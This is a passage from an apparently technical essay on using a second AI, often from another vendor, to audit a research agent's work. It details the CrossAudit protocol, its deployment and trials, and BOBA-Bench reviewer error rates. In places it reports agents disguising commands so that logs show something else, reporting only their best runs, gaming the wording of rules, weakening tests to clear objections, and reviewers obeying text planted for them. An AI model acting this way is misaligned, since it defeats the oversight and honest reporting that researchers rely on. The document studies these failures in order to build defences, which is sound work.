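| The research plan, if the producer filed it before the experiments | Read first and compare with what ran |
| The manuscript | Read next and check each claim against the records |
| Comments in the code and descriptions of changes | Treat as claims to check |
| The producer's reasoning, summaries, self-reviews and replies to criticism | Leave unread, at least until the auditor has filed its findings |

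The plan belongs with the records even though the producer wrote it, because the producer wrote it before there were any results to adapt it to. Comments in the code are harder to classify. In the Selenium task, the false explanation sat beside the faulty condition, so hiding the description of the change would not have kept the explanation from the auditor. Deleting every comment could remove information the auditor needs, such as the unit of a measurement. The auditor could instead read the code without comments, write down what it does, and then compare that account with the comments.

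Sometimes the records show what the producer did but not why. For example, the code may exclude three patients from an analysis with no stated reason. The auditor can then ask the producer for the reason and check the answer like any other claim, for instance by testing whether the same rule would have excluded anyone else.

The producer's reasoning can also contain evidence against the producer. An agent might write that it will report only the best of ten runs. A complete log would show all ten, but if the log is incomplete, the reasoning may be the only evidence. A laboratory could give the reasoning to a second auditor that can only add objections. A persuasive excuse in the reasoning could not then cancel an objection the first auditor had raised, but the extra objections might lead to more false blocks.

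This arrangement is a judgement based on indirect evidence, because neither METR nor Queen and colleagues gave the same auditor the same records with and without the producer's reasoning. Such a test would also need errors that the producer made unknowingly, since the producer's reasoning stays accurate when errors are planted afterwards.

Submitted material may also contain text aimed at the auditor. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found that reviewers of instruction files for AI agents sometimes obeyed the instructions they were meant to assess.

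The auditor has to receive everything the laboratory does not deliberately withhold. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, found that their software had counted a review as successful when the reviewer had received only part of its input. They reproduced the bug at four levels of truncation before fixing it. Their software had also accepted a well-formed verdict from a reviewer that had exited with an error. An auditor that receives half of a log may miss a problem in the other half, so the software should confirm that every file arrived whole before it accepts a pass.

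An auditor should trust records more than arguments only if the producer cannot edit the records. METR estimates that more than 7% of the transcripts it studied contained commands that agents had deliberately disguised, so that the log showed a different command from the one that ran. The cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more careful forgery could mislead any auditor that relied on the log, whichever company trained the auditor. The software that runs the experiments should therefore write the log itself, in a location where the producer has no write permission.

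## CrossAudit: a complete audit procedure, step by step

CrossAudit, which Dong and Chen published in August 2026, combines these separations into a full procedure for supervising a research agent. Unlike ARIS, it requires a second vendor. It also sets out what the auditor may object to, what happens when the two agents disagree, and what counts as proof that an audit took place.

The protocol consists of eight invariants, or rules that must hold at every step. A small reference program implements part of it, and a variant of that program runs in Dong's own chemistry project. Dong (2026) tests a later version, an installable package, in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*.

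### One increment from commit to receipt

CrossAudit stores its records in Git, a system for keeping successive versions of files. Each saved version, or *commit*, has an identifier that Git computes from its contents, so any change to the files produces a different identifier. The producer writes to one Git repository and the auditor to another.

Suppose the producer is the agent behind the treatment-effect increment. When it commits its code, results and report, a program in the audit repository starts and fetches exactly that version. The program uses the commit and its own records to work out which files to audit and which round this is. If the producer could supply those details, it could leave out a file it didn't want audited or reset the round count.

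The program confirms that the configuration names two different vendors, then runs the scripted checks. These might test that every number in the results has a unit and every input file exists. The treatment-effect increment would probably pass, since its numbers are genuine.

The program then sends the auditor the rulebook, the scripts' output and the increment's content. In the reference version the auditor has no tools, so it can read the code but not run it. Suppose one rule is that any technique the report credits with an improvement must appear in the code that produced that improvement. The auditor finds no propensities in the code and returns a blocking finding that cites this rule.

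Ordinary code, not the auditor, computes the verdict from the auditor's findings and the scripts' results. The code blocks the increment, commits the auditor's report to the audit repository and sends the verdict back to the producer. The producer corrects its report to describe the technique it actually used and commits again, which opens a second round.

If the second round finds no blocking problems, the program issues a *receipt* that links the verdict to the exact commit, the list of files, and the versions of the rulebook, scripts and prompt that produced it. Other software can check the receipt before allowing the result into a paper or starting a costly follow-up experiment. If the auditor still objects when the permitted rounds run out, the program opens a ticket for a person to decide.

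### The eight invariants

| | What must hold | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor comes from a different vendor, works without the producer's reasoning and has separate credentials | The auditor favours the work, shares its mistakes or adopts the producer's excuses |
| 2 | Every report, verdict, dispute and ruling is a commit | The history of the audit sits in private logs that no outsider can replay |
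| 3 | A report must cite the rules it applies, and an empty, malformed or uncited report goes to a person | A broken audit counts as a pass |
| 4 | Scripts run before the auditor, and no model can overturn a failed script | A model excuses a definite fault |
| 5 | The number of revision rounds has a limit | The agents go back and forth without end |
| 6 | Only an escalation interrupts a person, and advisory findings never stop the work | Minor comments use up the human attention that the audit should save |
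| 7 | A receipt names the commit, files and versions that the verdict covers | Someone presents an old verdict as approval of changed files |
| 8 | Nothing goes forward without a valid audit | An increment skips the audit, or passes only the scripts, and still enters the record |

The third invariant covers the case where an auditor confidently reports no findings because it did not do the work. CrossAudit treats a report without citations as a failed audit rather than a clean one. It also sends truncated and unreadable files to a person, which guards against the bug that Xu and Chen found in their own software.

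Only part of the first invariant concerns the vendor. The other seven would work the same way if both agents ran on Claude. If a laboratory adopted CrossAudit and its research improved, the improvement might be due to the scripts, the rulebook or the receipts, so it alone would be little evidence of the value of a second vendor.

### Which objections can stop the work

Dong and Chen call the rulebook a constitution. A person writes it and keeps it under version control. Each rule has an identifier, a severity, a list of the files it applies to, a test and a reason. The test must be *decidable*, meaning that a competent reader can settle it by looking at named files, without further judgement. For example, "Every number in the results file has a unit" is decidable, but "The analysis should be rigorous" is not.

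Decidable rules are hard to write. One of CrossAudit's rules required a unit and a source for "each numeric entry" in the results. In a trial with planted defects, two auditors disagreed about whether this covered figures that only described how well a calculation had converged, so Dong and Chen amended the rule. When they can't make a requirement precise enough, they turn it into advice or, where possible, a script.

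An auditor can block an increment only by citing a rule that has blocking severity. Otherwise it could stop sound work because it would have chosen another method or experiment. This requirement matters more when the auditor comes from a different company, since Kanke's comparison of experiment rankings suggests that models from different companies disagree more than models from the same company about which experiments are worth doing. The producer can also use the citation to see what to fix, and a person can check whether the rule applies.

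However, the auditor cannot block a fault that no rule covers. If the rulebook in the treatment-effect example did not mention the techniques a report credits, the auditor could only leave an advisory note. The work would go ahead, and a person might not read the note until much later. CrossAudit reduces this risk with two general rules. Missing evidence counts as a finding, and a question that the increment and the rulebook cannot settle goes to a person.

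Precise rules are also easier to satisfy without serving their purpose. A producer that must show propensities in its code could add a line that calculates them but never use the result. Dong and Chen expect capable producers to exploit the wording in this way. They propose that a person watch for this in the records and rewrite the rule.

Either agent may propose a new rule, but only a person can adopt it, and only between audit cycles. If the auditor could tighten the rules during a cycle, the producer might never meet them. Dong and Chen suggest making a stricter rule advisory at first, so the laboratory can see how often the rule would have blocked work and how often people disputed it before making it binding.

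### Why scripts run first

While preparing a later study, Dong and Chen tried to prevent arithmetic mistakes with a rule. Before claiming that two numbers disagreed, the auditor had to convert them to the same unit and state how large a difference it would tolerate. The auditor followed the rule, but on five sound increments it used the correct conversion constant and inputs and still got the multiplication wrong, by up to 0.0018 electronvolts (a unit of energy).

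The auditor was judging a discrepancy of only 0.000088 electronvolts, about a twentieth of its own arithmetic error. It declared two of the five increments contradictory, the two where its arithmetic was worst. A four-line script makes the same comparison correctly every time, so Dong and Chen stopped having the auditor make such comparisons. They treat the case as an illustration because it involved only one model and five increments. Still, there is little reason to have any vendor's model do a multiplication that a script can do for almost nothing.

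A failed script blocks the increment whatever the auditor concludes. Without this rule, a producer could persuade the auditor that a missing unit does not matter, or hide text in the submitted files telling the auditor to ignore it. If the auditor's reply is also malformed, the case goes straight to a person, because the producer cannot repair a broken audit.

No model can overrule a script, so a faulty one will block sound work until a person corrects it. A producer that could edit the scripts could make them approve anything. Dong and Chen therefore say people should review changes to the scripts as carefully as changes to the rulebook.

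To measure which errors scripts and a model auditor each catch, Dong later took 74 correct results from small scientific programs and made a faulty copy of each. In 49 of the copies, the program's log, the results file and the report did not match, for example because two digits in the report were swapped. In the other 25, all three files gave the same wrong value.

CrossAudit's scripts compare the files with one another. They flagged all 49 inconsistent copies, none of the 25 consistent ones and none of the sound originals. The model auditor, an OpenAI model that read each item four times, flagged 23 of the 25 consistent errors, 21 of them for a sound reason. It usually found them by working out the answer from the code. In one case the code gave a value of 1 for the difference between two probability distributions, but the report said 1000.

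The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 originals. Four of these flags were wrong. The other eight were correct, because the test materials contained mistakes that Dong had not intended. The results do not show how well the auditor would have found the 49 inconsistencies by itself, since its prompt already included the scripts' findings.

A script can also catch an error that appears consistently in every file. One that re-ran each program and compared the output with the report caught 70 of the 74 faults. It missed the other four because the altered values were so close to zero that the comparison treated them as equal. Re-running was easy here because the programs were small. When a simulation takes days, repeating it would use too much computing time, so an auditor that can estimate the answer from the code is more useful.

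The scripts and the auditor complemented each other more clearly on datasets. Dong planted faults in 140 small tables of physical measurements. A script written from the tables' documentation flagged 92 of them, the auditor flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. Of 140 sound tables, the script flagged none and the auditor flagged four.

The auditor was better than the script at catching faults that depend on what the columns mean. One table gave an impossible mean atomic radius of 1.6 picometres for three atoms whose radii differed by as much as 135 picometres. The planted fault had converted only that mean to a different unit. But the auditor missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which the script caught easily.

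One of CrossAudit's designers ran the test on small files with planted faults, so the exact rates may not apply to real research. The division of work between the script and the language model is more convincing than those rates, because a script can be expected to compare 120 rows more reliably than a model but to miss a physical impossibility it wasn't written to check for.

A mistake in Dong's own research shows the same limit. One study compared how an auditor judged a program under different descriptions of the task. Automated checks correctly confirmed that the program was identical in every condition, but it was the wrong program. The auditor read it 384 times before Claude, which was running the study, noticed the mistake while reading the results. Neither the checks nor a reviewer had caught it.

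### Revisions and disputes

The packaged version allows up to three rounds of revision for a blocked increment by default, and users can change this limit. Any limit guarantees that the process ends with either a pass or a human decision. Without one, the two agents could spend money indefinitely on a disagreement that neither can settle. The producer would also have more chances to find wording that satisfies the auditor without fixing the problem, a risk Yang and colleagues warn about in ARIS.

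Three rounds may not be enough for complicated work. Dong had a model from a second vendor, gpt-6-astra, review the reports on the studies of general-purpose code. Eight of them took three to 11 rounds, and the main report took 21. Many of the later refusals concerned repairs Claude had made in response to the previous round, not the original measurements. With a three-round limit, most of these reports would have gone to a person.

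A producer can also clear an objection by weakening the test that exposed the fault, so the package checks each revision before accepting it. It rejects edits outside the files under audit and warns the auditor if the producer has deleted an assertion (a line that stops the program when a condition is false), skipped a test or added code that silently catches every error.

Sometimes the auditor is wrong, and a producer that obeys a false block may damage sound work. CrossAudit lets the person in charge dispute a finding by naming the rule and giving reasons. The auditor then rereads the case once and either withdraws the finding with a recorded reason or upholds it. If it upholds the finding and no rounds remain, the case goes to a person.

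The producer itself is not allowed to dispute a finding, because its defence would bring its reasoning back into the audit, and the first invariant is supposed to keep that reasoning out. A person who thinks the rule itself is wrong has to amend it, and the amendment takes effect only in a later cycle, so that no one can change the rules to rescue a particular result.

Queen and colleagues describe a similar exchange in DiscoveryAgent. An audit agent reported a statistical inconsistency, and a researcher pointed to a figure that supported the original number. The agent recognised that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew its objection. That was the right outcome, but a model that responds to good evidence may also withdraw a valid objection when a confident person is mistaken. CrossAudit records the reason, so someone else can at least check the decision later.

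### What the software enforces

The reference program consists of three GitHub workflow files and two Python programs of a few hundred lines. Dong and Chen say that it aims at all eight invariants but implements only selected checks. They learned about some of the gaps from auditors. After two audits had led to repairs, a third, by a model from another vendor, found that nothing called the code for verifying receipts. Another check, meant to confirm the version of the rulebook, could never fail. Dong and Chen have since fixed both.

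Two gaps remained in the reference program. First, it saves the report and the verdict in the repository, but not the complete prompts and replies exchanged with the auditor. A reader can see which rule the auditor cited, but cannot confirm what the auditor saw or whether the software dropped part of the auditor's answer. This falls short of the second invariant, that the repositories should be enough to reconstruct the audit.

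The other gap is that CrossAudit's verdicts are not enforced by default. GitHub lets a repository's owner block any change that has not passed a named check. CrossAudit can supply the check, but the user has to turn on the blocking. Until then, work that fails the audit can still be merged. Dong and Chen insist on separate names for a setup that only publishes verdicts and one that enforces them, because a reader could easily assume that a published verdict had some effect.

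CrossAudit does not supervise the operator either. An operator could enter false vendor names, repeat an audit until it passed, or rewrite the history before publishing it. A complete set of receipts shows that the published record is consistent, but not that it includes every attempt.

The package that Dong describes closes some of these gaps. It will not run if the configuration names the same vendor twice. If nobody has declared the producer's vendor, the audit can still run, but the receipt records that the software could not establish independence. The package also logs the cost of every model call and a hash of the prompt, which is a short code computed from the text. The hash can confirm that a saved prompt is the right one, but nobody can recover a lost prompt from its hash.

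The package also changes how much power the auditor has. If the auditor raises a blocking finding that no script supports, the project's settings determine whether it blocks the increment or goes to a person. Sending it to a person protects sound work from the auditor's mistakes but uses more of the human time that the procedure is supposed to save.

All of this evidence comes from CrossAudit's designers, and the only live deployment they describe is Dong's. Use by an unrelated laboratory would better test whether other people can write workable rules and keep up with the escalations.

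### The chemistry deployment

The deployment supervises a project that screens additives for perovskites, a family of crystalline materials. A Claude-based agent plans the calculations, launches them on rented computers and commits the results. The auditor runs on OpenAI's Codex command-line tool. A controller run by neither agent checks every commit the auditor makes, so it can detect a rewritten record but not prevent one.

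Unlike the protocol, this setup gives the auditor tools, uses four levels of severity for findings instead of two, and keeps some of the controller's records outside the repositories. A finding also blocks only particular activities, such as publishing a claim or submitting a large batch of calculations. It never interrupts calculations that are already running, and a person has to approve every large batch regardless of the findings.

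The first audit took less than six minutes and blocked the work because some files did not match their recorded hashes and some commits had faulty records of their origin. Over the first seven cycles, which took two days, the number of findings fell from seven to four, three, two, one, one and none. The early cycles covered a backlog of old work and the later ones mostly covered new increments, so the drop may not reflect steady improvement.

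The decline did not last, and later cycles usually produced one to three findings each. By 3 August 2026, the deployment had completed 21 audit cycles with 23 distinct findings. Ten of these came up more than once, bringing the total to 39 occurrences. Scripts detected 11 of the occurrences, and the auditor identified 28 by judgement.

Dong and Chen count 20 of the 23 findings as confirmed closed; the other three were still open. A finding counts as closed when the producer commits a fix that names it and the fix passes a later audit. Closure doesn't show that the finding was a real fault, because the records would look the same if the auditor had objected to something correct and the producer had changed it anyway. Nobody independently established how many of the 20 were real faults.

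One rule accounts for 25 of the 39 occurrences and came up in 16 of the 21 cycles. If a script could test that rule, much of the auditor's work in this project might not need a model. The labels don't show whether a script could have caught these faults, because they record only what did catch them.

The audits took a median of six minutes and a maximum of about 18. The median gap before the next audit was 34 minutes, including repairs and idle time, so auditing was not the bottleneck. But the records do not show how much time people spent on it, so we cannot tell whether the procedure achieved its main purpose of saving human attention.

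They also cannot show that a second vendor helped, because there was no control condition, such as a Claude auditor with the same files, tools and rulebook. Such an auditor might have raised the same findings. The deployment did not save the producer's sessions either, so nobody can test what the producer would have caught by reviewing its own work. The 11 occurrences that came from scripts did not depend on the auditor's vendor.

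The auditor also changed during the deployment, and the records name four different models. A later cycle could therefore have fewer findings because the research improved, the increment was simpler, or the new auditor missed more problems. Dong and Chen claim only that the procedure can run unattended for a single researcher.

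## Can an AI auditor tell sound work from unsound work?

The fifth premise of the case for a second vendor is that an auditor's verdicts are good enough to act on. The findings from CrossAudit's chemistry deployment cannot show this, because an auditor that objected to everything would produce a long list of findings too. To test an auditor's judgement, researchers have to give it work they already know to be sound or unsound and count its mistakes on both.

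### Two error rates and one score

An auditor's *detection rate*, $d$, is the share of unsound increments that it blocks. Its *false-block rate*, $f$, is the share of sound increments that it blocks. *Youden's J*, a score devised for medical tests, is the difference between them:

$$J = d - f$$

A perfect auditor has a J of 1. An auditor that blocks everything, passes everything or decides by coin toss has a J of 0, because it is as likely to block sound work as unsound work.

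Suppose a producer submits 200 increments, 20 of them defective, and the auditor blocks 18 of those 20, a detection rate of 90%. If its false-block rate is 5%, it also blocks nine of the 180 sound increments, so two in three of its 27 blocks are correct. If its false-block rate is 50%, it also blocks 90 sound increments, and only one in six of its 108 blocks is correct. A person who spends half an hour on each block would need 13.5 hours in the first case and 54 in the second. J is 0.85 in the first case and 0.40 in the second, although the detection rate is the same.

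J does not depend on how common defects are, but the workload does. If only two of the 200 increments were defective, the auditor with the 5% false-block rate would stop the work about 12 times, and about two of those stops would be correct. The share of correct verdicts is an even worse guide. An auditor that passed all 200 of the original increments would be right 90% of the time but find no defects.

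J also gives equal weight to the missed-defect rate and the false-block rate. A laboratory about to publish, or to start a month of calculations, might accept more false blocks in return for fewer missed defects. It therefore needs to know both rates, but many studies of AI reviewers report only one.

### A trial in which one auditor blocked everything

Dong and Chen measured both rates in a small trial of CrossAudit's rulebook. A program generated 30 synthetic increments, left ten of them clean and planted 43 defects in the other 20. The defects belonged to ten classes. Dong and Chen expected that scripts could catch four classes and that the other six would require reading.

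Three auditors each checked the same increments once against the same rulebook. The first was CrossAudit's set of scripts. The second was a group of Claude agents that each read one increment and shared no memory. The third was OpenAI's gpt-5.1, which is older than any of the OpenAI models in BOBA-Bench. The J values below come from the three auditors' verdicts.

| Auditor | Defects found (of 43) | Defects expected by chance | Defective increments blocked (of 20) | Clean increments blocked (of 10) | J |
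|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 17 | 4.8 | 15 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Claude configuration | 38 | 22.4 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| GPT configuration | 41 | 31.8 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The GPT configuration found the most defects, but it was useless for deciding which work should go ahead because it blocked all 30 increments. Dong and Chen point out that a dummy auditor that always blocked would have produced the same verdicts. A study that counted only the defects found would have ranked the GPT configuration first.

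Some of the GPT configuration's 41 hits were also luck. It raised 113 findings, compared with 63 for the Claude configuration, and an auditor that raises many findings will match some planted defects by chance. To estimate how many, Dong and Chen shuffled the defects among the increments 2,000 times while keeping each auditor's findings fixed. After shuffling, the GPT configuration's findings still matched an average of 31.8 of the 43 defects. Its actual total was 9.2 higher, which is 82% of the 11.2 defects not matched by chance. The same calculation gives 76% for the Claude configuration. Stricter scoring, which also considers where in the increment the findings pointed, reverses the order, with 81% for Claude and 68% for GPT.

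In a direct comparison, the two auditors disagreed on seven defects. The GPT configuration alone found five of them, and the Claude configuration alone found the other two. One increment could contain several defects, and each auditor covered all of them in a single reply, so the 43 results are not independent. The test therefore swapped the two auditors' results at random, one whole increment at a time, and counted how often the gap was at least the observed three defects. This happened 46% of the time (p = 0.46), so the trial gives no reason to think that either configuration finds more defects.

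The clear difference between the Claude and GPT configurations is on the clean increments, and most of it may come from CrossAudit's ambiguous rule that "each numeric entry" needs a unit and a source. The synthetic increments gave no sources for their convergence figures. The Claude configuration read the rule as intended and raised no objection, while the GPT configuration applied it to every number. Dong and Chen think many of the GPT configuration's 26 blocking findings there were correct under a literal reading of the rule, but they did not record a ruling on each one.

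If they are right, a better rule could have prevented many of the false blocks without any change to the auditor. A false-block rate therefore depends on both the auditor and the rulebook, so a laboratory can't assume that a rate from someone else's test will apply to its own setup. Dong and Chen don't report repeating the trial with the amended rule.

The Claude configuration's perfect score also warrants caution. An auditor that blocks none of ten clean increments could still wrongly block up to about 26% of clean increments in the long run. The prompt named the kinds of defect that the program had planted, which no auditor of real research would know in advance.

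### The audit that broke the trial's seal

Dong and Chen had intended the trial to be blind. They preregistered the design and published a hash of the list of planted defects so that they could later prove they had not changed it. An agent from a second vendor then audited their repository and reported problems serious enough to block it.

The list of planted defects had been public since the day Dong and Chen registered the trial, because the setting meant to keep it out of the repository contained the wrong path. Anyone could also have rebuilt the list, since the program that planted the defects and its random seed were public. The model auditors may never have seen the list, but nobody could prove that they hadn't. The audit also found that the Claude configuration's original score, 43 out of 43, relied on a scoring table that Dong and Chen had extended after the results were in. Under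 the table they had fixed beforehand, the score is 38.

They accepted every finding and now call the results exploratory. These findings are a better example of useful auditing than anything in the trial itself, because the faults were real and anyone could confirm them by opening a file. But nobody knows what the auditor missed, or whether a model from the producer's own vendor would have found the same problems.

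Even with its seal intact, the trial could not have tested the argument for using a second vendor. A conventional program wrote the increments, so neither model was auditing work by its own family, and there was no self-preference or shared error to avoid. The two model configurations also ran in different software with different sampling settings, so any gap between their results could have come from the software or settings rather than the vendor.

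### Ten models reviewing finished code

Cuadron and Gupta ran a much larger test with BOBA-Bench. They took 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations. Because of the pairing, a reviewer cannot score well just by approving code from stronger models or code for easier requests.

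Each reviewer worked in a fresh copy of the project, where it could read the code and write and run tests. It had up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time to accept the code, reject it or abstain. It had neither the name of the model that wrote the code nor the hidden tests that determined whether the code was correct. The reviewer also could not compare the two versions, because every review started from scratch.

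| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | J | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 0.15 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% | 0.08 | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% | 0.05 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 0.03 | 5% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% | 0.04 | 7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94% | 1% | 0.01 | 4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 91% | 1% | −0.02 | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 0.04 | 13% |
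| GPT-6.1 | 42% | 57% | 0.01 | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 0.01 | 9% |

(Reviews that ended without a verdict count against J, so it can be lower than the first two columns suggest.)

The Claude, GLM and Kimi reviewers were lenient and accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT reviewers were strict, at least with code they had not written, and rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. They rejected correct and wrong code at nearly the same rate, so their strictness did almost nothing to help them tell the two apart.

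If these rates held for the 200 increments in the earlier example, GPT-6 Astra would stop about 117 of them, including 12 of the 20 defective ones. Picking 117 increments at random would catch just as many. Claude Opus 5.5 would stop about 19 and catch four or five defects, compared with two in a random 19. About three quarters of the defects would still remain in the record.

One reason for the poor results is that most of the faulty code had already passed the agents' own tests. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, and 59% of the faulty submissions followed a test run with no failures.

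The reviewers' tests were not much better than the authors'. Even Claude Opus 5.5's tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 13% of pairs. In a related experiment, four models wrote tests from the request alone, and only 30% to 56% of their test sets passed the human developers' correct code. A test that requires something not in the request will reject sound work, which may partly explain why the GPT reviewers were strict.

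Other faults lay outside the request. In the runs that supplied the wrong code, 28% of failures involved breaking something that had worked before. In one project, a request was for three markers that each turned a function into a command. Two of the markers worked on their own. The next request was for markers that could be combined on one function. GPT-5.6 made the combination work, and every visible test of that part of the program passed, but those two markers stopped working alone. Someone who judged the code only by the second request would have had no reason to object. Research steps also build on earlier ones, so an auditor needs to know what the earlier ones established.

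The hidden tests were sometimes at fault too. An AI judge re-ran the suspicious cases among 4,787 failed requests and attributed 795 failures (17% of the total) to tests that required more than the request did or conflicted with it. If the same share applied to the reviewed code, a flawless reviewer would still reject about 83% of the "wrong" items and reach a J of about 0.83. Unfair tests therefore can't explain why the best J was only 0.15.

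### What a correct verdict is worth

The reviewers' weakness matters because a reliable verdict would help the agents. In another part of the study, the hidden tests took the reviewer's place. If any of these tests failed after a request, the agent was told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the code in a fresh conversation. The average share of 20-request chains that the agents completed rose from 51% to 59%.

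The gain ranged from one percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and was statistically clear for seven of the ten models. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke a working test, by three to nine points. Telling the agent which tests had failed was more effective, so an auditor that can identify the fault is more useful than one that only blocks the submission. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of its faulty submissions in one attempt when it knew the names of the failing tests, compared with 17% when it knew only that something was wrong. Repeating the bare message up to four times raised the latter figure to only 29%.

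Cuadron and Gupta also tested the effect of false alarms from the outside check. On 100 chains, the check caught every wrong submission but also rejected a fixed share of correct ones at random. In these runs, each agent kept one conversation for the whole chain.

| Outside check | GPT-6 Astra: chains completed | GPT-5.6: chains completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 44% |
| No false alarms | 64% | 60% |
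| Rejects 10% of correct submissions | 64% | 58% |
| Rejects 50% of correct submissions | 53% | 47% |

Occasional false alarms did little harm, since about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left the code working. When the check rejected 50% of correct submissions, most of its benefit was lost. The damage was worse when every repair began in a fresh conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 69% of the 100 chains without a check, 76% with an accurate check and 67% with one that rejected half of its correct submissions. With that last check, it used a third of its model calls on unnecessary repairs.

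The GPT reviewers had false-block rates close to that 50% setting and also missed 40% to 55% of the wrong code, whereas the simulated check missed none. Replacing the hidden tests with one of these reviewers would probably cancel the whole gain. A lenient reviewer would do less damage but would seldom send the message when the agent needed it.

### Where auditors do better

An AI auditor is more accurate when it can compare a claim with a record of what happened. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a test by Luo and colleagues that used equal numbers of sound and flawed cases from AI research systems. Some of the flaws had arisen naturally, and the researchers had induced the others. Audits of the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, compared with 81.5% for audits that also had the files from the research process.

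Accuracy on a balanced set is the average of $d$ and $1-f$, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1. An auditor given only the manuscript has a J of 0.07, about as poor as most of the code reviewers, and the extra files raise it to 0.63. If the remaining errors were split evenly between misses and false blocks, an auditor with the extra files would stop about 50 of the 200 increments in the earlier example and catch 16 of the 20 defects. A person would have to read a quarter of the work instead of all of it, and would find nothing wrong in about two-thirds of the stopped increments.

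Scores are even higher on planted faults. Queen and colleagues falsified claims after the research was finished, then gave an auditor DiscoveryAgent's full records. It reached an F1 equivalent to a J of about 0.93. In Dong's test on tables of physical measurements, the script's J was 0.66 and the model auditor's was 0.44. Blocking whatever either of them flagged would give 0.77.

These scores probably overstate how well the same auditors would catch a producer's own mistakes, because the original records are less likely to contradict those mistakes. The result from Luo and colleagues is more informative because their cases included natural flaws.

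Research on AI peer review also seems encouraging, but its measures are easy to misread. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave AI reviewers 30 papers without planted errors, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and a panel judged which of the reviewers' objections were clearly false. On the astrophysics papers, the panel judged fewer than 9% of objections clearly false for every system except two open-weight ones. On the machine-learning papers, the rate was below 10% for six of the nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the other three.

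GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to the 15 machine-learning papers, almost nine per paper, and 12 of them (9%) were clearly false. This is a share of objections, so it doesn't show how many papers received a false one. The 12 could all concern one paper or be spread over 12 papers, so if one false objection were enough to block a paper, the false-block rate could be anywhere from 7% to 80%. A more structured prompt reduced the total to 69 objections and the false ones to nine, so the false share rose to 13% even though there were fewer false objections.

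In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) measured only detection. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, while all of them together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, where he had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

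Pooling several auditors looks attractive on these figures, but it also increases false alarms. If nine auditors each independently blocked 5% of sound increments, and any one of them could stop the work, together they would block 37% of sound increments. Litvak did not count false alarms, so his results cannot show whether the pooled list would be worth reading.

### Why disagreement is not detection

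An auditor from another vendor will often disagree with one from the producer's vendor, but disagreement alone doesn't show that the second auditor found something the first missed. In CrossAudit's trial, the two model configurations disagreed about all ten clean increments, which contained no planted defects, because they had read one rule differently. Dong and Chen concede that their original claim about this disagreement was unfalsifiable, because they would have counted any difference between the auditors as support for using two vendors.

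The BOBA-Bench results show the same thing on a larger scale. GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60% of the wrong code and 58% of the correct code, while GLM-5.3 rejected at most 6% of the wrong code and about 1% of the correct code. GPT-6 Astra must therefore have been the only one of the two to reject at least roughly 54% of the wrong code and 57% of the correct code. A person who investigated every disagreement between the two models would find about the same share of wrong code as in the full set. Blocking code only when both models reject it would almost eliminate false blocks, but it would catch at most 6% of the wrong code.

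When two models disagree about a recomputed number, at least one of them is wrong, but when they disagree about whether an analysis is adequate, both may have a defensible reading of a vague rule. The operator then learns that the rule is vague, which is useful but is not a fault in the research.

Agreement between models from different vendors is not a reliable sign of quality. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 each accepted more than nine in ten pieces of wrong code, so both must have accepted most of the same wrong code.

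### Working with a strict or a lenient auditor

An operator can still get some value from an imperfect auditor by relying only on its informative verdicts, which for a lenient auditor are the blocks. If one increment in ten is defective, as before, then at the rates in BOBA-Bench a pass from Claude Fable 5 would lower the chance of a defect only from 10% to about 9.5%, while a block would raise it to nearly 40%. Someone should read each block, which would be rare, and treat a pass as if no audit had taken place. A pass should not replace a random spot check or a repeat of an important experiment.

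A strict auditor blocks work too often for anyone to read every block. Dong and Chen hope that people will eventually need to look only at escalated cases. They acknowledge that an auditor like their GPT configuration would escalate every increment, so people would again have to check everything.

The operator should first find out why the auditor is so strict. In CrossAudit every blocking finding cites a rule, so a person can run the auditor on work already known to be sound and see which rules it cites. If one rule accounts for most of the false blocks, rewriting it or turning it into a script may solve the problem. If the false blocks are spread across many rules and the auditor still blocks sound and unsound work equally often, new wording is unlikely to help. In that case, a person would find as many faults by reading randomly chosen increments as by reading the same number of blocked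 ones.

Requiring evidence also makes a strict auditor easier to work with. In the chemistry deployment, findings come with a command to paste into a terminal, so a person can confirm a scripted finding in seconds. A laboratory could require a similar command for the auditor's own objections and treat objections without one as advice. The command should show a mismatch in the existing records, such as a reported value that differs from the results file. A new test that the auditor has written is weaker evidence, because many tests that models wrote for BOBA-Bench failed correct code.

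Before relying on either kind of auditor, a laboratory should measure both error rates on its own past work. If an auditor blocks none of ten sound increments, its false-block rate could still be as high as 26%. It takes 59 sound increments without a false block to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 5%. For the unsound increments, the producer's real mistakes are better than planted ones, even if there are only a few dozen. The laboratory would have to repeat the measurement after changing the model, the prompt or the rulebook, because any of these changes can affect both rates.

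## Does the change of vendor itself help?

When a laboratory brings in an auditor from another company, it usually changes several things besides the vendor. The work gets a second review, possibly by a stronger model than the one that produced it. The audit uses extra computation, which the producer could have used to recheck its own work, and a new prompt, typically with instructions to look for faults. Any of these changes could reduce the number of remaining errors, and a laboratory can often make all of them without a second vendor.

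The *vendor effect* is the part of an audit's benefit that comes from the change of vendor itself, rather than from the auditor's skill, effort or instructions. An experiment has to rule out these other explanations to isolate it.

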